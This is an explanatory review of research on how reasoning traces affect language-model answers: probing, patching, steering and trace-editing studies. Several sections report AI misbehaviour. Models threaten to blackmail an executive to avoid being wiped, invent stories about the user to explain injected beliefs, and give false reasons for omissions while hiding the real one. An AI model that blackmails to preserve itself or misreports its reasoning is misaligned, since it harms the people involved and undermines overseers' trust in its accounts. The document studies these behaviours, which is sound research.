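Writing more text can also undo a wrong start. The researchers gave stronger models the first fifth of a weaker model's trace that was heading for a wrong answer on GPQA-Diamond. The stronger models were right 21–34% of the time when forced to answer immediately, and 43–68% of the time when they could continue the reasoning first. But on 7–11% of GPQA-Diamond questions, a model's answer went from right to wrong over the course of its own trace.

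### What fixed depth rules out

These experiments show that some answers change as the model writes, but the cause could be recall or computation. The case for computation begins with mathematical proofs about what a transformer can do without intermediate steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) summarises the main results. Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that transformers cannot solve certain problems without a chain of thought. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that the problems transformers can solve without one all belong to a class called TC⁰.

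TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The circuit's size grows at most polynomially with the input's length, and its gates can check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. The proofs assume that the transformer also has a fixed depth and calculates with limited precision. Proving that a given problem is out of reach often requires a further assumption, widely believed but unproven, that TC⁰ does not contain certain step-by-step problems.

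Written steps remove the limit on depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that these steps let a transformer solve a larger class of problems. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that, given enough steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute what a much deeper circuit computes.

For example, five cups stand in a row with a coin under the second. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then those in 1 and 5, then 1 and 3, and finally 3 and 4. A trace can record the coin's position after each swap:

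2 → 5 → 1 → 3 → 4

The model needs only the previous number and the next swap to write each number. The order matters, since without the first swap the coin would have stayed in position 2 throughout. There are ten ways to choose two cups, so there are 10²⁰ possible lists of twenty swaps. Training text can't have covered more than a tiny fraction of them. The model may have stored the rule for a swap, but it has to work out where the coin ends up.

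A large model might manage four swaps in a single pass. The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, and Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear how much these results restrict models with more than a hundred layers. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that a particular model uses what it writes.

### When do arithmetic sub-answers appear?

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model works out each intermediate result. The researchers gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" The models had to write out the equations, find B = 5 and then A = 6, which they did almost perfectly. The researchers trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable, and counted a value as computed once a probe could read it with more than 90%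 accuracy.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes before the chain read the value of B correctly 50.5% of the time and the value of A 17.9% of the time. During the chain, they reached 100% and 97.4%. In longer problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2", the best probes before the chain were correct 50.6% of the time for C, 22.6% for B and 18.1% for A. Every value that required a calculation and contributed to the answer passed the threshold only after the chain had begun. When the problem included an extra sum that the answer didn't depend on, no probe read its result correctly more than 44% of the time.

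Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies activations from a model's run on one problem into its run on another. Patching parts of the chain often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while patching the question had little effect. They conclude that the models compute the answers as they write.

The patching experiment shows that the written steps can determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the model had computed nothing before writing them, because the researchers kept the text of the chain fixed. By the time the model had to give A, the chain already contained "A = 1 + 5", so the model no longer needed any value it had computed while reading the question. The chain also repeated "B = 2 + 3" just before giving B, which let the model calculate B again.

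Merin re-examined the probes using minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Any difference between the activations at a later token must then come from that one change. When Merin varied a digit in a word problem, a probe that compared the variants could identify the digit from the last token of the prompt 79–88% of the time on average in three models, and more often in a fourth. An ordinary probe trained on a few dozen kinds of question managed only 12–27%, and even 45,000 training questions raised this to 52% at best. So an ordinary probe can miss information that is certainly there. (This is less of a problem for the arithmetic task, where only the numbers, signs and letters vary. On bare additions, ordinary probes read the digits almost perfectly.)

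The opposite mistake would be to conclude that the model has already calculated B because a probe can detect it. An irrelevant number or colour name was just as detectable at the last token, so a probe that identifies B half the time may be picking up the 2 and the 3 without the model having added them.

Merin then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B computes B early and carries it forward when it has to answer without a chain. Take two problems with the same answer:

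- A = 4 + B, B = 2 + 1, so B = 3 and A = 7
- A = 2 + B, B = 4 + 1, so B = 5 and A = 7

Suppose we copy the activations from the second problem into the first at all five tokens between the sum for B and the position where the model gives its answer. If those activations carry B = 5, the model should add it to the 4 in its own problem and answer 9, which is wrong for both problems. In 2,000 pairs like this, the model gave the predicted answer only 0.2–0.3% of the time. Replacing the activations at the digit that differed, such as the 2 in "2 + 1", produced the predicted answer in 88–90% of pairs. The model evidently used the original digits rather than a value of B stored at the tokens in between.

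In a further test, which used pairs of problems with different answers, the copied activations produced the other problem's answer about 8% of the time. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. The model may therefore begin to form a complete answer slightly before it has to give one, but there is little evidence that it does so earlier.

This supports Kudo and colleagues for direct answers, though only in one model and with single-digit problems. When the model writes a chain, which is the case Kudo and colleagues studied, Merin's tests can't show whether it also computes B beforehand. That seems unlikely, because a model that is about to write out the calculation has less need to do it early than one that must answer at once.

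### Combining facts learned separately

Questions that link two facts involve both recall and computation. Balesni and colleagues trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. No training text contained the answer, although the models had practised on similar questions about 450 other couples.

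The models could recall the individual facts almost perfectly. With a chain of thought they usually combined them correctly, but their direct answers were no better than chance, so the correct city was not settled before the trace. The trace lets the model recall the two facts in turn and connect them, as in the example of the climate of France's capital.

The order of the layers may be an obstacle. To answer in a single pass, the model has to identify Hay in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace. The researchers tried to arrange this in Llama by training facts like the one that identifies Hay into lower layers and facts like her birthplace into higher ones, but direct answers stayed close to chance. They suggest that the model learns to represent "Hay" in one form when it is the answer to a question and in another when it is the subject. Writing the name would convert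 the answer form into the subject form, because the model reads the name back as ordinary input.

Under other conditions, Llama could answer directly. It did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and it had some success when only the first fact was invented. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and it could already name Scala's creator. When asked only the second part of such questions, it was right about 65% of the time. It answered the full questions without a trace about 20% of the time, about a third of what it would have scored by combining the two parts perfectly.

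Merin's experiment with capitals fits this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B had learned about real cities and countries from ordinary text, and it found the right capital in one pass, using the country as an intermediate step without naming it. More capable models have also answered some questions that take three linked steps with only filler in place of written reasoning. How much a model has to write down therefore depends on the number of steps, the model, and how it learned the facts.

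## What changes inside the model when it reads its own trace?

Written steps alter the activations of later forward passes, but many of these changes may not affect the answer. To find those that do, researchers change activations directly and check whether the answer changes. Their results suggest that a few activations can switch on a way of working the model already has. The results reveal less about how a particular sentence in a trace affects what follows.

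### Patching, ablation and steering

In the walker example, the model advises against the walk in 10 runs out of 100 when its trace contains the sentence about the well-marked path, and in 85 out of 100 when it contains the sentence about November. Researchers might suspect that the November sentence affects the advice through a single state, meaning the activations at one token in one layer.

In activation patching, they run the model on both traces and save the activations. They then repeat the run with the path sentence, overwrite the suspected state with the one from the November run, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model now says no 60% of the time, the state has reproduced

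(60 − 10) / (85 − 10) = 67%

of the sentence's effect. Copying the state in the other direction tests whether the effect depends on it. Percentages for different states can add up to more than 100, because two states may carry the same information.

A successful patch shows that a state can change the answer, but not what the state represents. The state might represent the sunset time, a cautious disposition or just the word "no". This problem is worse in late layers. If researchers copy the final layer's state at the token just before the answer, the next token will always match the source run, whatever effect the trace had.

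Ablation removes part of a model's internal state. Researchers often first split the state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few of many thousands of features. They then subtract a feature and measure the answer's probability. If the probability falls, the feature contributed to the answer, though it might have contributed just as much without the trace. If the probability doesn't fall, other features may have made up for the loss.

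Steering adds a direction to the model's activations. If adding a "caution" direction changes the model's answer to no, then more caution is enough to change the answer. But the November sentence could still have changed it by making the model recall the sunset time, rather than by making it more cautious.

The effects that these experiments look for can fail to appear, whereas an equivalent change to the weights exists for any text. But an intervention can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, so a good experiment compares it with random changes of the same size.

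### Moving a state from a reasoning run into a direct answer

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) used patching on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B first worked through 1,319 problems step by step. The researchers then prompted the models to give only the final number. At the last token of this second prompt, they replaced one layer's state with the same layer's state from one token of the reasoning. The model then wrote its reply without further intervention.

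Without a patch, Llama solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly and 84.6% with reasoning. For 99.5% of problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. That figure is inflated by the number of attempts, because the researchers tried every token of each trace at about half the layers. In a sample of 100 problems, Llama had about 650 successful patches per problem. The average success rate of a patch is more informative, and in Llama it was about 20% in early layers and 30% in middle and late ones.

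To check that the content of the states mattered, the researchers replaced the successful patches in that sample with random vectors of the same magnitude. Only 20.7% of these replacements still produced the right answer. The more closely a vector resembled the original, the more often it succeeded. However, the comparison overstates the advantage of the real states because the researchers had selected patches that worked. Trying random vectors at every location, including those where the real patch had failed, would give a fairer baseline.

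Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that individual states often contain enough information to solve the problem, even when the original reasoning went wrong. Their breakdown of what Llama wrote after a patch suggests another explanation:

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full step-by-step reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| Brief, one-step reasoning | 36.6% |
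| Only an answer | 10.8% |

The patched model did little better than the unpatched model's 8.7% when it gave only an answer, but it did well when it reasoned despite being told not to. So the patch seems to have helped mainly by making the model reason, and the new reasoning then solved the problem. States from the last quarter of a trace did a little better, with 15.3% of answers given without reasoning correct, so late states may carry some of the answer itself.

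Other results fit this explanation. Patching in states from verbs worked three or four times as often as patching in states from the numbers going into a calculation. When the model could write a long reply, patching from a single well-chosen place in the first quarter of the trace let it solve up to 80% of the problems, close to Llama's normal accuracy with reasoning. Such an early state is unlikely to contain the solution, since the models that Kudo and colleagues studied generally worked out intermediate values only after they had begun writing.

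A failed trace can supply a useful patch even if it contains no hidden solution. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. Llama's original trace gave the number of pears as 29. After a patch from the word "find" in that trace, the model started again and got the correct total of 490 pieces of fruit.

Patching in states from traces about other problems would test this. If a state from a problem about eggs helped the model solve the one about George's fruit as often as a state from the fruit problem's own trace, the patch must have carried a tendency to reason rather than the solution. If only states from the same problem worked, they must contain something specific to that problem.

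### Removing what the trace contributed

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, approached the question from the other side. They began with a prompt that contained reasoning and overwrote the states at the reasoning's positions with states from a prompt that lacked it. As a control, they overwrote the same number of randomly chosen states elsewhere in the prompt. For each layer they then calculated an index:

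index = (D_trace − D_control) / (D_trace + D_control)

Each D is the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. If overwriting the reasoning lowers it by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The index is zero if the control lowers it as much as overwriting the reasoning does, or if both falls are negligible.

The index measures relative damage, so falls of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 0.5. Even a very important trace can score zero if the control patch destroys something equally important, such as the question.

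On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the average index across layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning, rather than size alone, makes a model depend more on its chain of thought. They describe scores near zero as possible signs of bypass, where the model reaches its answer without using the written reasoning.

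They also acknowledge that a model may read the trace in an early layer and move the information to a later token, in which case overwriting the trace's positions in higher layers would have no effect. This is less likely to explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which scored zero in every layer, but damage from the control patch could explain it.

The experiments have more basic problems. Each StrategyQA result comes from only 20 prompts, and the reasoning consisted of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, not the model's own trace. The experiments also matched states by position number. The prompt without reasoning is shorter, so the same position can hold different text in the two prompts or fall past the end of the shorter one.

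The result for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is weaker still. The index was close to zero on all ten questions, but the supposed reasoning in these prompts was just the sentence "Let's think step by step," so there was no argument for the model to bypass.

The GSM8K prompts did include worked solutions. For DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot model, the index was zero on 5 of 20 problems and reached 0.868 on another. Problems needing more calculation reportedly tended to have a higher index, as the computation account predicts. With so few problems and one old model, this is only weak evidence for that account.

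### Do direct and reasoned answers share features?

A trace might strengthen features that also support the model's direct answer, as the recall account would suggest. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the state from which each model produces its answer, with and without a trace, and split both states into features with the same sparse autoencoder. On average, between a third and three quarters of the features active without a trace were also active after one.

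They then subtracted these shared features from the direct run. The table shows how much this lowered the probability of Qwen3-8B's answer, and how much subtracting features found only in the direct run lowered it. Both drops are in percentage points, averaged across layers.

| Questions | Shared features removed | Direct-only features removed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 92.4 | 17.8 |
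| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 79.8 | 17.0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 64.2 | 17.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 16.9 | 9.6 |

The shared features clearly mattered more than the others on the multiple-choice questions. They also seemed enough by themselves. When the researchers kept only the shared features, the answer's probability recovered completely on average, compared with 45% for random sets of the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, random sets recovered 92–94%, so the shared features had little advantage over them.

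The control in the right-hand column is weaker than described. The researchers meant to remove as many direct-only features as shared ones, but on LogiQA, Qwen3-8B had an average of only 39 direct-only features to remove, compared with 61 shared ones. The shared features may also have mattered because they were strongly active. Removing the same number of the strongest features, shared or not, lowered the answer's probability by 67.8 points on LogiQA, about as much as removing the shared ones.

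The choice of questions is a bigger limitation for the recall account. Wang and colleagues used only questions the model answered the same way with and without a trace, which excluded cases where a trace changed the answer. The shared features might just represent the answer both runs were about to give. Features associated with the letters A to D made almost no difference, but that doesn't rule this out, because a model can also represent what an option says.

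The smaller effect on GSM8K could mean that direct and reasoned answers depend on different features when the model has to calculate. It could also reflect a lower starting probability. A model that has to produce a number without working through the problem first may give even its preferred answer only a modest probability, which then can't fall very far. Dividing each fall by the starting probability would make the tasks easier to compare.

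### Is reasoning a mode that the model already has?

The patched Llama began to reason despite instructions not to, which suggests that models have an internal state that sets off reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for this state in six models. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions under two instructions, one to answer directly and one to reason step by step. They compared the features at the first step of the reply, picked those that differed most between the two, and tested which ones improved direct answers when strengthened. They then used the best feature, or a small number of features, on new questions.

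The researchers intervened only at the first step of the reply. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and average reply length in tokens.

| Model | Direct | Direct, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

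He and colleagues describe the steered accuracy as comparable to that of step-by-step prompting. This is fair for some of the models, but Gemma 3 12B fell 22 points short. The gains were smaller on a logical deduction task. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, steering took Llama 3.3 70B from 41.9% to 44.9% and made no real difference to Llama 3.1 8B. (Step-by-step prompting scored below direct answering on GPQA, but many of those replies were about 500 tokens long with little variation, so a length limit may have cut them off.)

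The token counts show that the steered models were still reasoning in writing. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 53 tokens instead of 12, which is enough for several lines of arithmetic. The feature may therefore have only started the model writing, with the improvement coming from what it wrote. To find out, researchers could strengthen the feature and force the model to answer immediately. If accuracy fell back to the level of unsteered direct answers, as it nearly did for Llama's bare answers in the patching study, the feature must improve accuracy through the text the model writes.

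*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests the broader claim that a base model can already carry out the individual kinds of reasoning, and that further training mainly teaches it when to use them. The researchers built a hybrid in which the base model writes all the text. For each kind of reasoning, they trained a vector that produces that reasoning when added to the base model's activations. A reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add and when.

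If the hybrid matched the reasoning model, the base model must already have had most of the necessary ability, because one vector per kind of reasoning cannot store the solutions to hundreds of different problems. But the reasoning model contributes more than timing to the hybrid. The researchers trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token where the two disagreed, so the vectors could contain some of what the reasoning model had learned. Adding the same vectors at random moments would show how much the timing contributes.

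A mode of this kind fits the behaviour account well. The opening of a trace could have the same effect as the steering vector, making the model more likely to keep reasoning. The computation account could also be right, since on an arithmetic problem the change in behaviour may help only because it leads to computation.

### Does steering follow the same route as the trace?

Even if steering reproduced everything a trace does, the trace might work differently. Adding either a direction for nightfall or one for physical danger could make the model advise against the walk, while the November sentence might affect only the nightfall direction. To show that steering and the trace work through the same feature, researchers need to show that the trace changes that feature about as much as steering does, and that undoing this change removes the trace's effect.

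He and colleagues have done part of this for the instruction to reason step by step. They chose features that respond to the instruction and report that suppressing them lowers accuracy even when the instruction is present. But they measured the features at the start of the reply, before there was a trace, so their evidence is about how an instruction starts reasoning, not about how a sentence in the trace affects the text after it.

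*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) is a warning against reading too much into a direction that controls behaviour. Vitenko tried to make reasoning models check their work less often. He took 35 places in a single trace where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt. Using a pair of models, he translated the activations there into text, edited the text so that it predicted an ordinary next step, and translated it back. This gave him one direction, which he added at paragraph breaks in other traces. Adding it cut the length of GSM8K replies by 45.8% and accuracy by only 0.8 points.

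The direction did not capture how the model decides when a check is worthwhile. On competition problems, where checks matter more, steering along it reduced accuracy by 3 to 7 points. A probe could predict fairly well whether the next paragraph would contain a check that corrected a wrong answer, but Vitenko's two selective versions did no better than steering everywhere. On hard problems, full-strength steering also made Qwen3-1.7B switch to Chinese in 37% of its replies, so steering did more than reduce doubt.

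### How a question reaches a stored fact

On the recall account, related facts in a trace make an answer easier to reach, so they should change how the model looks it up. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this lookup in *From Parameters to Answers*, using questions such as which continent Kenya is in. Their models answered without reasoning traces, but the method could be used on traces too.

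They distinguish content, the retrieved fact (Africa), from routing, which determines which fact the model retrieves. To separate them in Qwen 2.5 3B, they recorded the model's state at the end of the question for two countries on different continents, such as Kenya and China, and took the difference. They used six reference countries to estimate how the model represents continents, and removed that part from the difference. They also removed a direction that the model uses to choose between records supplied in a prompt. The remainder was their candidate for routing.

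Let *h* be the state for Kenya, *m* the midpoint between the two countries' states, and *r* the routing direction, with length one. Kenya's position along it is

a = r · (h − m)

The researchers then edited the state in two ways:

- deletion: h − a r
- reversal: h − 2a r

If Kenya is at 3, China is at −3. Deletion moves Kenya to 0, where this direction favours neither country, and reversal moves it to −3. For comparison, the researchers made random changes of the same size.

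Reversing the routing direction changed both the answer and the continent that later layers represented. Edits to the direction began to have an effect only after it had grown stronger, while the model's representation of the continent was still forming. We would expect this order if the request guides the retrieval.

The remaining difference may still contain information about Africa or Asia as well as routing, because six countries give only a rough estimate of how the model represents continents. The pattern also varied between models. When Wei and colleagues put two countries in the same prompt and asked about one, the routing and content stages partly overlapped in Gemma, and Llama had no sustained run of layers in which routing affected the answer.

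A similar edit could test factual priming. Researchers could ask an open model for the tenth king of Nepal, give it Gekhman and colleagues' list of the other nine, and check whether the list moves the model's state towards the right request before the name Birendra appears. If it did, and if undoing that movement made the model fail again, that would be evidence that the list helped by improving retrieval. Filler with the same number of tokens should not produce this movement.

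### When the change begins outside the trace

A trace can also reflect a change that began outside it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked six reasoning models for a haiku on one subject, such as a cellphone. While each model processed the end of the prompt, he added activations recorded when it was preparing to write about another subject, such as a quark. He stopped intervening before the model wrote its first word.

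The models reasoned about the injected subject as though the user had asked for it. When told to repeat the request word for word, they named the injected subject in 47 of 48 combinations of model and subject. In the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 95 of 96 haiku were about the injected subject. The answer depended on which subject Ou injected. In one model, words for a subject had an average probability of 0.84 in the answer when Ou injected that subject, and 0.05 when Ou injected a different one.

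Adding a reminder of the true subject to the prompt hardly helped. 92% of the poems were still only about the injected subject, 5% covered both subjects and 3% were only about the true one. In 46% of its traces after this reminder, the smallest Qwen-based model explained the conflict by inventing a story about the user, for example that the user had changed their mind. The model that Cox and colleagues steered into calling Lionel Messi a basketball player did something similar.

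The injection came before both the trace about quarks and the poem about quarks, but someone who read only the text would probably conclude that the trace led the model to write the poem. The same could happen without any injection, if a question about a long walk in November made a model cautious before it wrote anything.

The trace may still have helped keep the poem on the injected subject, because later passes read the word "quark" in it. Ou describes the reasoning as amplifying the injected concept. But the altered activations at the end of the prompt also remain available to every later pass, so they could have set the poem's subject directly. Two swaps would help separate these routes. Giving the quark trace to an unaltered model would show whether the text is enough to change the subject, and giving the altered model a trace about cellphones would show whether the injection still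 works when the text contradicts it.

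## Can a changed trace alter what a model does, not only what it recalls?

According to the behaviour account, a sentence in a trace can change how a model tends to act for as long as the sentence stays in the context. Many experiments show that editing a trace changes a model's decisions. But the inserted text often contains an instruction, in which case following the instruction explains the change as well as priming does. Edits without instructions are better tests of priming, but researchers have tried fewer of them.

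### Hints that name the outcome

Ou altered models' activations before the models wrote anything. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, instead inserted text into the trace. They asked three reasoning models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The inserted text, or hint, told the model to leave that item out and gave a reason. In one version the reason was plausible, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. In an extreme version, the reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

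The researchers sampled 100 lists per question from each model, with and without each hint. The table shows how often the list included the expected item.

| Model | No hint | Plausible reason | Hatred of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The hints clearly changed the answers. But every hint also stated the result the researchers were looking for, so a model that left Einstein out may only have been following an instruction. In that case, the effect would be a trick in the sense used here. Priming could also produce the same list, if a reminder about pseudo-science made Einstein seem a less suitable choice.

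The extreme hint helps separate these explanations because its reason applies to every scientist. A model that took on a hatred of humans would have no grounds for listing Marie Curie or Alan Turing instead. But the models left out the person the hint named and filled the list with others. They seem to have followed the instruction and ignored that its reason applied equally to the people they listed.

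Two of the three models also left out the expected item more often after the extreme hint than after the plausible one. If the models had been responding to the reasons in the hints, we would expect the sensible reason to be more persuasive. A simpler explanation is that the extreme hint gives its instruction twice and the plausible hint gives it once. The force of the wording seems to matter little. Hao and colleagues tested a milder version of the extreme hint, in which the model said only that it didn't "really like humans". This version also gave the instruction twice, and DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item just 28.1% of the time.

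A more informative test would insert only the reason, a remark about pseudo-scientific groups, without mentioning leaving anyone out. If the model still left Einstein off its lists, obedience could not explain the omission.

### Does it matter where the hint appears?

Hao and colleagues also tried placing one extreme hint in the user's message, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the trace. They tested only one question, about important American presidents, on one model, DeepSeek-R1. The model left out Abraham Lincoln in all three cases, so the comparison gives no evidence that a hint changes what the model does more when it is in the trace than when it is elsewhere.

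The hint's position did change how the model described the decision. When the hint was in the user's message, the model treated it as the user's wish and later said so. When it was in the trace, the model called it "my own decision" and later gave the user a different explanation. However, the hint contained the words "my own decision", so the model may simply have repeated them.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked each model why it had not mentioned the missing item. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it presented the hint's reason as the model's own. After the extreme hint, Qwen3-8B disclosed the reason in 1.0% of answers, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. After the plausible hint, the figures were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. In the other answers, the models usually invented a reason, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

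These rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question only when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 answers, one for every list they generated with a hint. If they asked about every list, many of DeepSeek-R1's answers were about lists that included the item, where there was no omission to explain. Among lists that left the item out, its disclosure rate could then be as high as 63% (35.3 / 56.4) after plausible hints, but only about 7% after extreme hints.

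The sample conversations also begin by telling the model that its reasoning is private and that the user can't see it, which may make it less likely to disclose the reason. To check their method, the researchers inserted obvious reasons for leaving something out, such as the fact that Isaac Newton did not live in the 20th century. The models gave these reasons over 95% of the time. This shows that the judge model could recognise disclosure, but a model could give Newton's dates without using its trace.

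Another result comes closer to showing a shift in behaviour. The researchers measured how far Qwen3-8B's activations pointed along a direction linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They took the reading at the last token of the follow-up question. It averaged +0.25 when the model went on to withhold the extreme hint's reason, −0.29 when it disclosed it, and −0.26 when there had been no hint. The model's state therefore differed before it began its explanation. But Qwen3-8B disclosed the extreme hint in only about 50 of 5,000 answers, and the researchers did not test whether changing the activations would change the explanation.

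Whatever the exact rates, a model's own account is not a reliable way to tell how a trace affected its answer, so researchers have to compare what the model does under different traces.

### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

An inserted sentence can fail to change a model's behaviour because it sounds out of place, whatever it means. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish off-policy edits, which use text the model would not plausibly have written at that point, from on-policy edits, which use text it could plausibly have written. They obtain the on-policy text by resampling.

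The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy edits in a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, and some models threaten to expose him. In a related scenario, the model reports private information to others. The researchers added short sentences to the traces that might deter these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other traces, by the same model or a different one. For on-policy edits, the model wrote several possible next sentences and the researchers kept those closest to the intended meaning.

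Off-policy sentences mostly had effects close to zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the harmful behaviour. The researchers got similar results at randomly chosen points in the trace.

The next forward pass processes a sentence in the same way whoever wrote it, so the two kinds of edit can differ in effect only because their sentences differ. It is therefore not quite right to conclude that models respond to their own words and disregard other people's.

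One difference between the resampled and off-policy sentences is how specific they are. In one trace, the model wondered whether the executive's lover could use his passcode to interfere with the wipe. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", which rejects that particular scheme. The off-policy sentences included "But I'm not sure", which could be about anything. Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it compose sentences, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. High probability is therefore not enough to make a sentence as effective as a resampled one, and the effect may depend on raising a relevant objection. To test this, someone could read each trace and write an objection as specific as the resampled one.

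The two kinds of edit differed less in their immediate effects than in their final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the edit had not been made after 11% of resampled sentences and 25–28% of inserted ones. It changed its plan after 67% of resampled sentences and 62–65% of inserted ones. The new plan was not always better. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model's reasoning moved from the executive's passcode to how to use his affair.

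On mathematics problems, the model ignored 32% of resampled sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones. On-policy edits may therefore have an advantage only in open-ended decisions.

### Why a later comparison found the opposite

In a later comparison, posted on an online forum, researchers also tried to reduce blackmail by editing DeepSeek-R1's traces. Inserting prepared text at random points, about once for every tenth of the trace, worked better than resampling. For resampling, they had the model rewrite any passage containing words such as "leverage" and "pressure" until the words were gone or it had made ten attempts. Resampling didn't help, even when they allowed more rewrites per trace.

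The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used resampling for different purposes. Macar and colleagues selected sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. The forum researchers only excluded certain words, which left the model free to make the same threat in other words. Macar and colleagues found that when they removed a sentence that set out a plan, the model often restated the idea later in the trace, and they had to resample repeatedly to get rid of it.

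The inserted texts also differed. Prepared text that recurs throughout a trace is harder to ignore than a vague expression of doubt that appears once, and it may work as an instruction. That is good enough for a developer who wants less blackmail, but it doesn't show that the text made the model more ethical, just as the missing Einstein doesn't show that the hint made a model dislike him. A fair comparison would use the same number of sentences, with the same meaning, in both conditions.

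### Does talk of survival lead to blackmail?

Traces in the blackmail scenario often contain statements like "My primary goal is survival." If a simple version of the behaviour account is right, writing such a sentence should make the model more likely to protect itself by any means. Macar and colleagues tested this with four reasoning models. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled each trace 100 times from every sentence.

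To measure a sentence's importance, they compared two distributions of outcomes. Let P(a) be the probability of outcome *a* when the sentence is present, and P′(a) its probability when nothing with a similar meaning appears at that point or later. Then

importance = Σ P′(a) × log(P′(a) / P(a))

where the sum runs over outcomes such as explicit blackmail, a professional appeal or acceptance of the wipe. Statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a sense of scale, suppose there were just two outcomes and the chance of blackmail fell from 60% to 57% without the sentence. With natural logarithms, the importance would be

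0.57 × log(0.57 / 0.60) + 0.43 × log(0.43 / 0.40) ≈ 0.002

These statements were also the easiest to remove permanently. Adding more of them to a trace made almost no difference either, whether the researchers inserted or resampled them.

Sentences that set out a plan scored higher, but the measure is biased towards them because it counts only continuations in which the plan never reappears. A model that never mentions a plan to blackmail someone is unlikely to do it. The same bias would tend to raise the score for self-preservation, so its low score is more convincing.

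Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are more like rationalisations than causes, but acknowledge that the model could have a motive that doesn't depend on them. The prompt describes the coming wipe and instructs the model to consider whether it will be able to keep pursuing its goals. If that has already raised the probability of a self-protective disposition to 0.95, a sentence six times as likely under that disposition raises it only to 0.99. The sentence would then have little effect here, though it might have a large effect in a conversation where the model didn't already have that disposition. The result does show that a model can state a disposition in its trace without the statement much affecting what it does.

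### Models often recover from edits

Models are much harder to divert when a question has a checkable answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the traces of nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. At five points in each trace, they made one of seven kinds of edit, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of the trace so far. The model then continued from the edited trace eight times.

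Most of the models gave the right answer in at least five of eight attempts on nearly every problem. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Edits near the start did the most harm. In one case the researchers put a passage about American slavery into a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote that the passage had nothing to do with the problem, then continued solving it.

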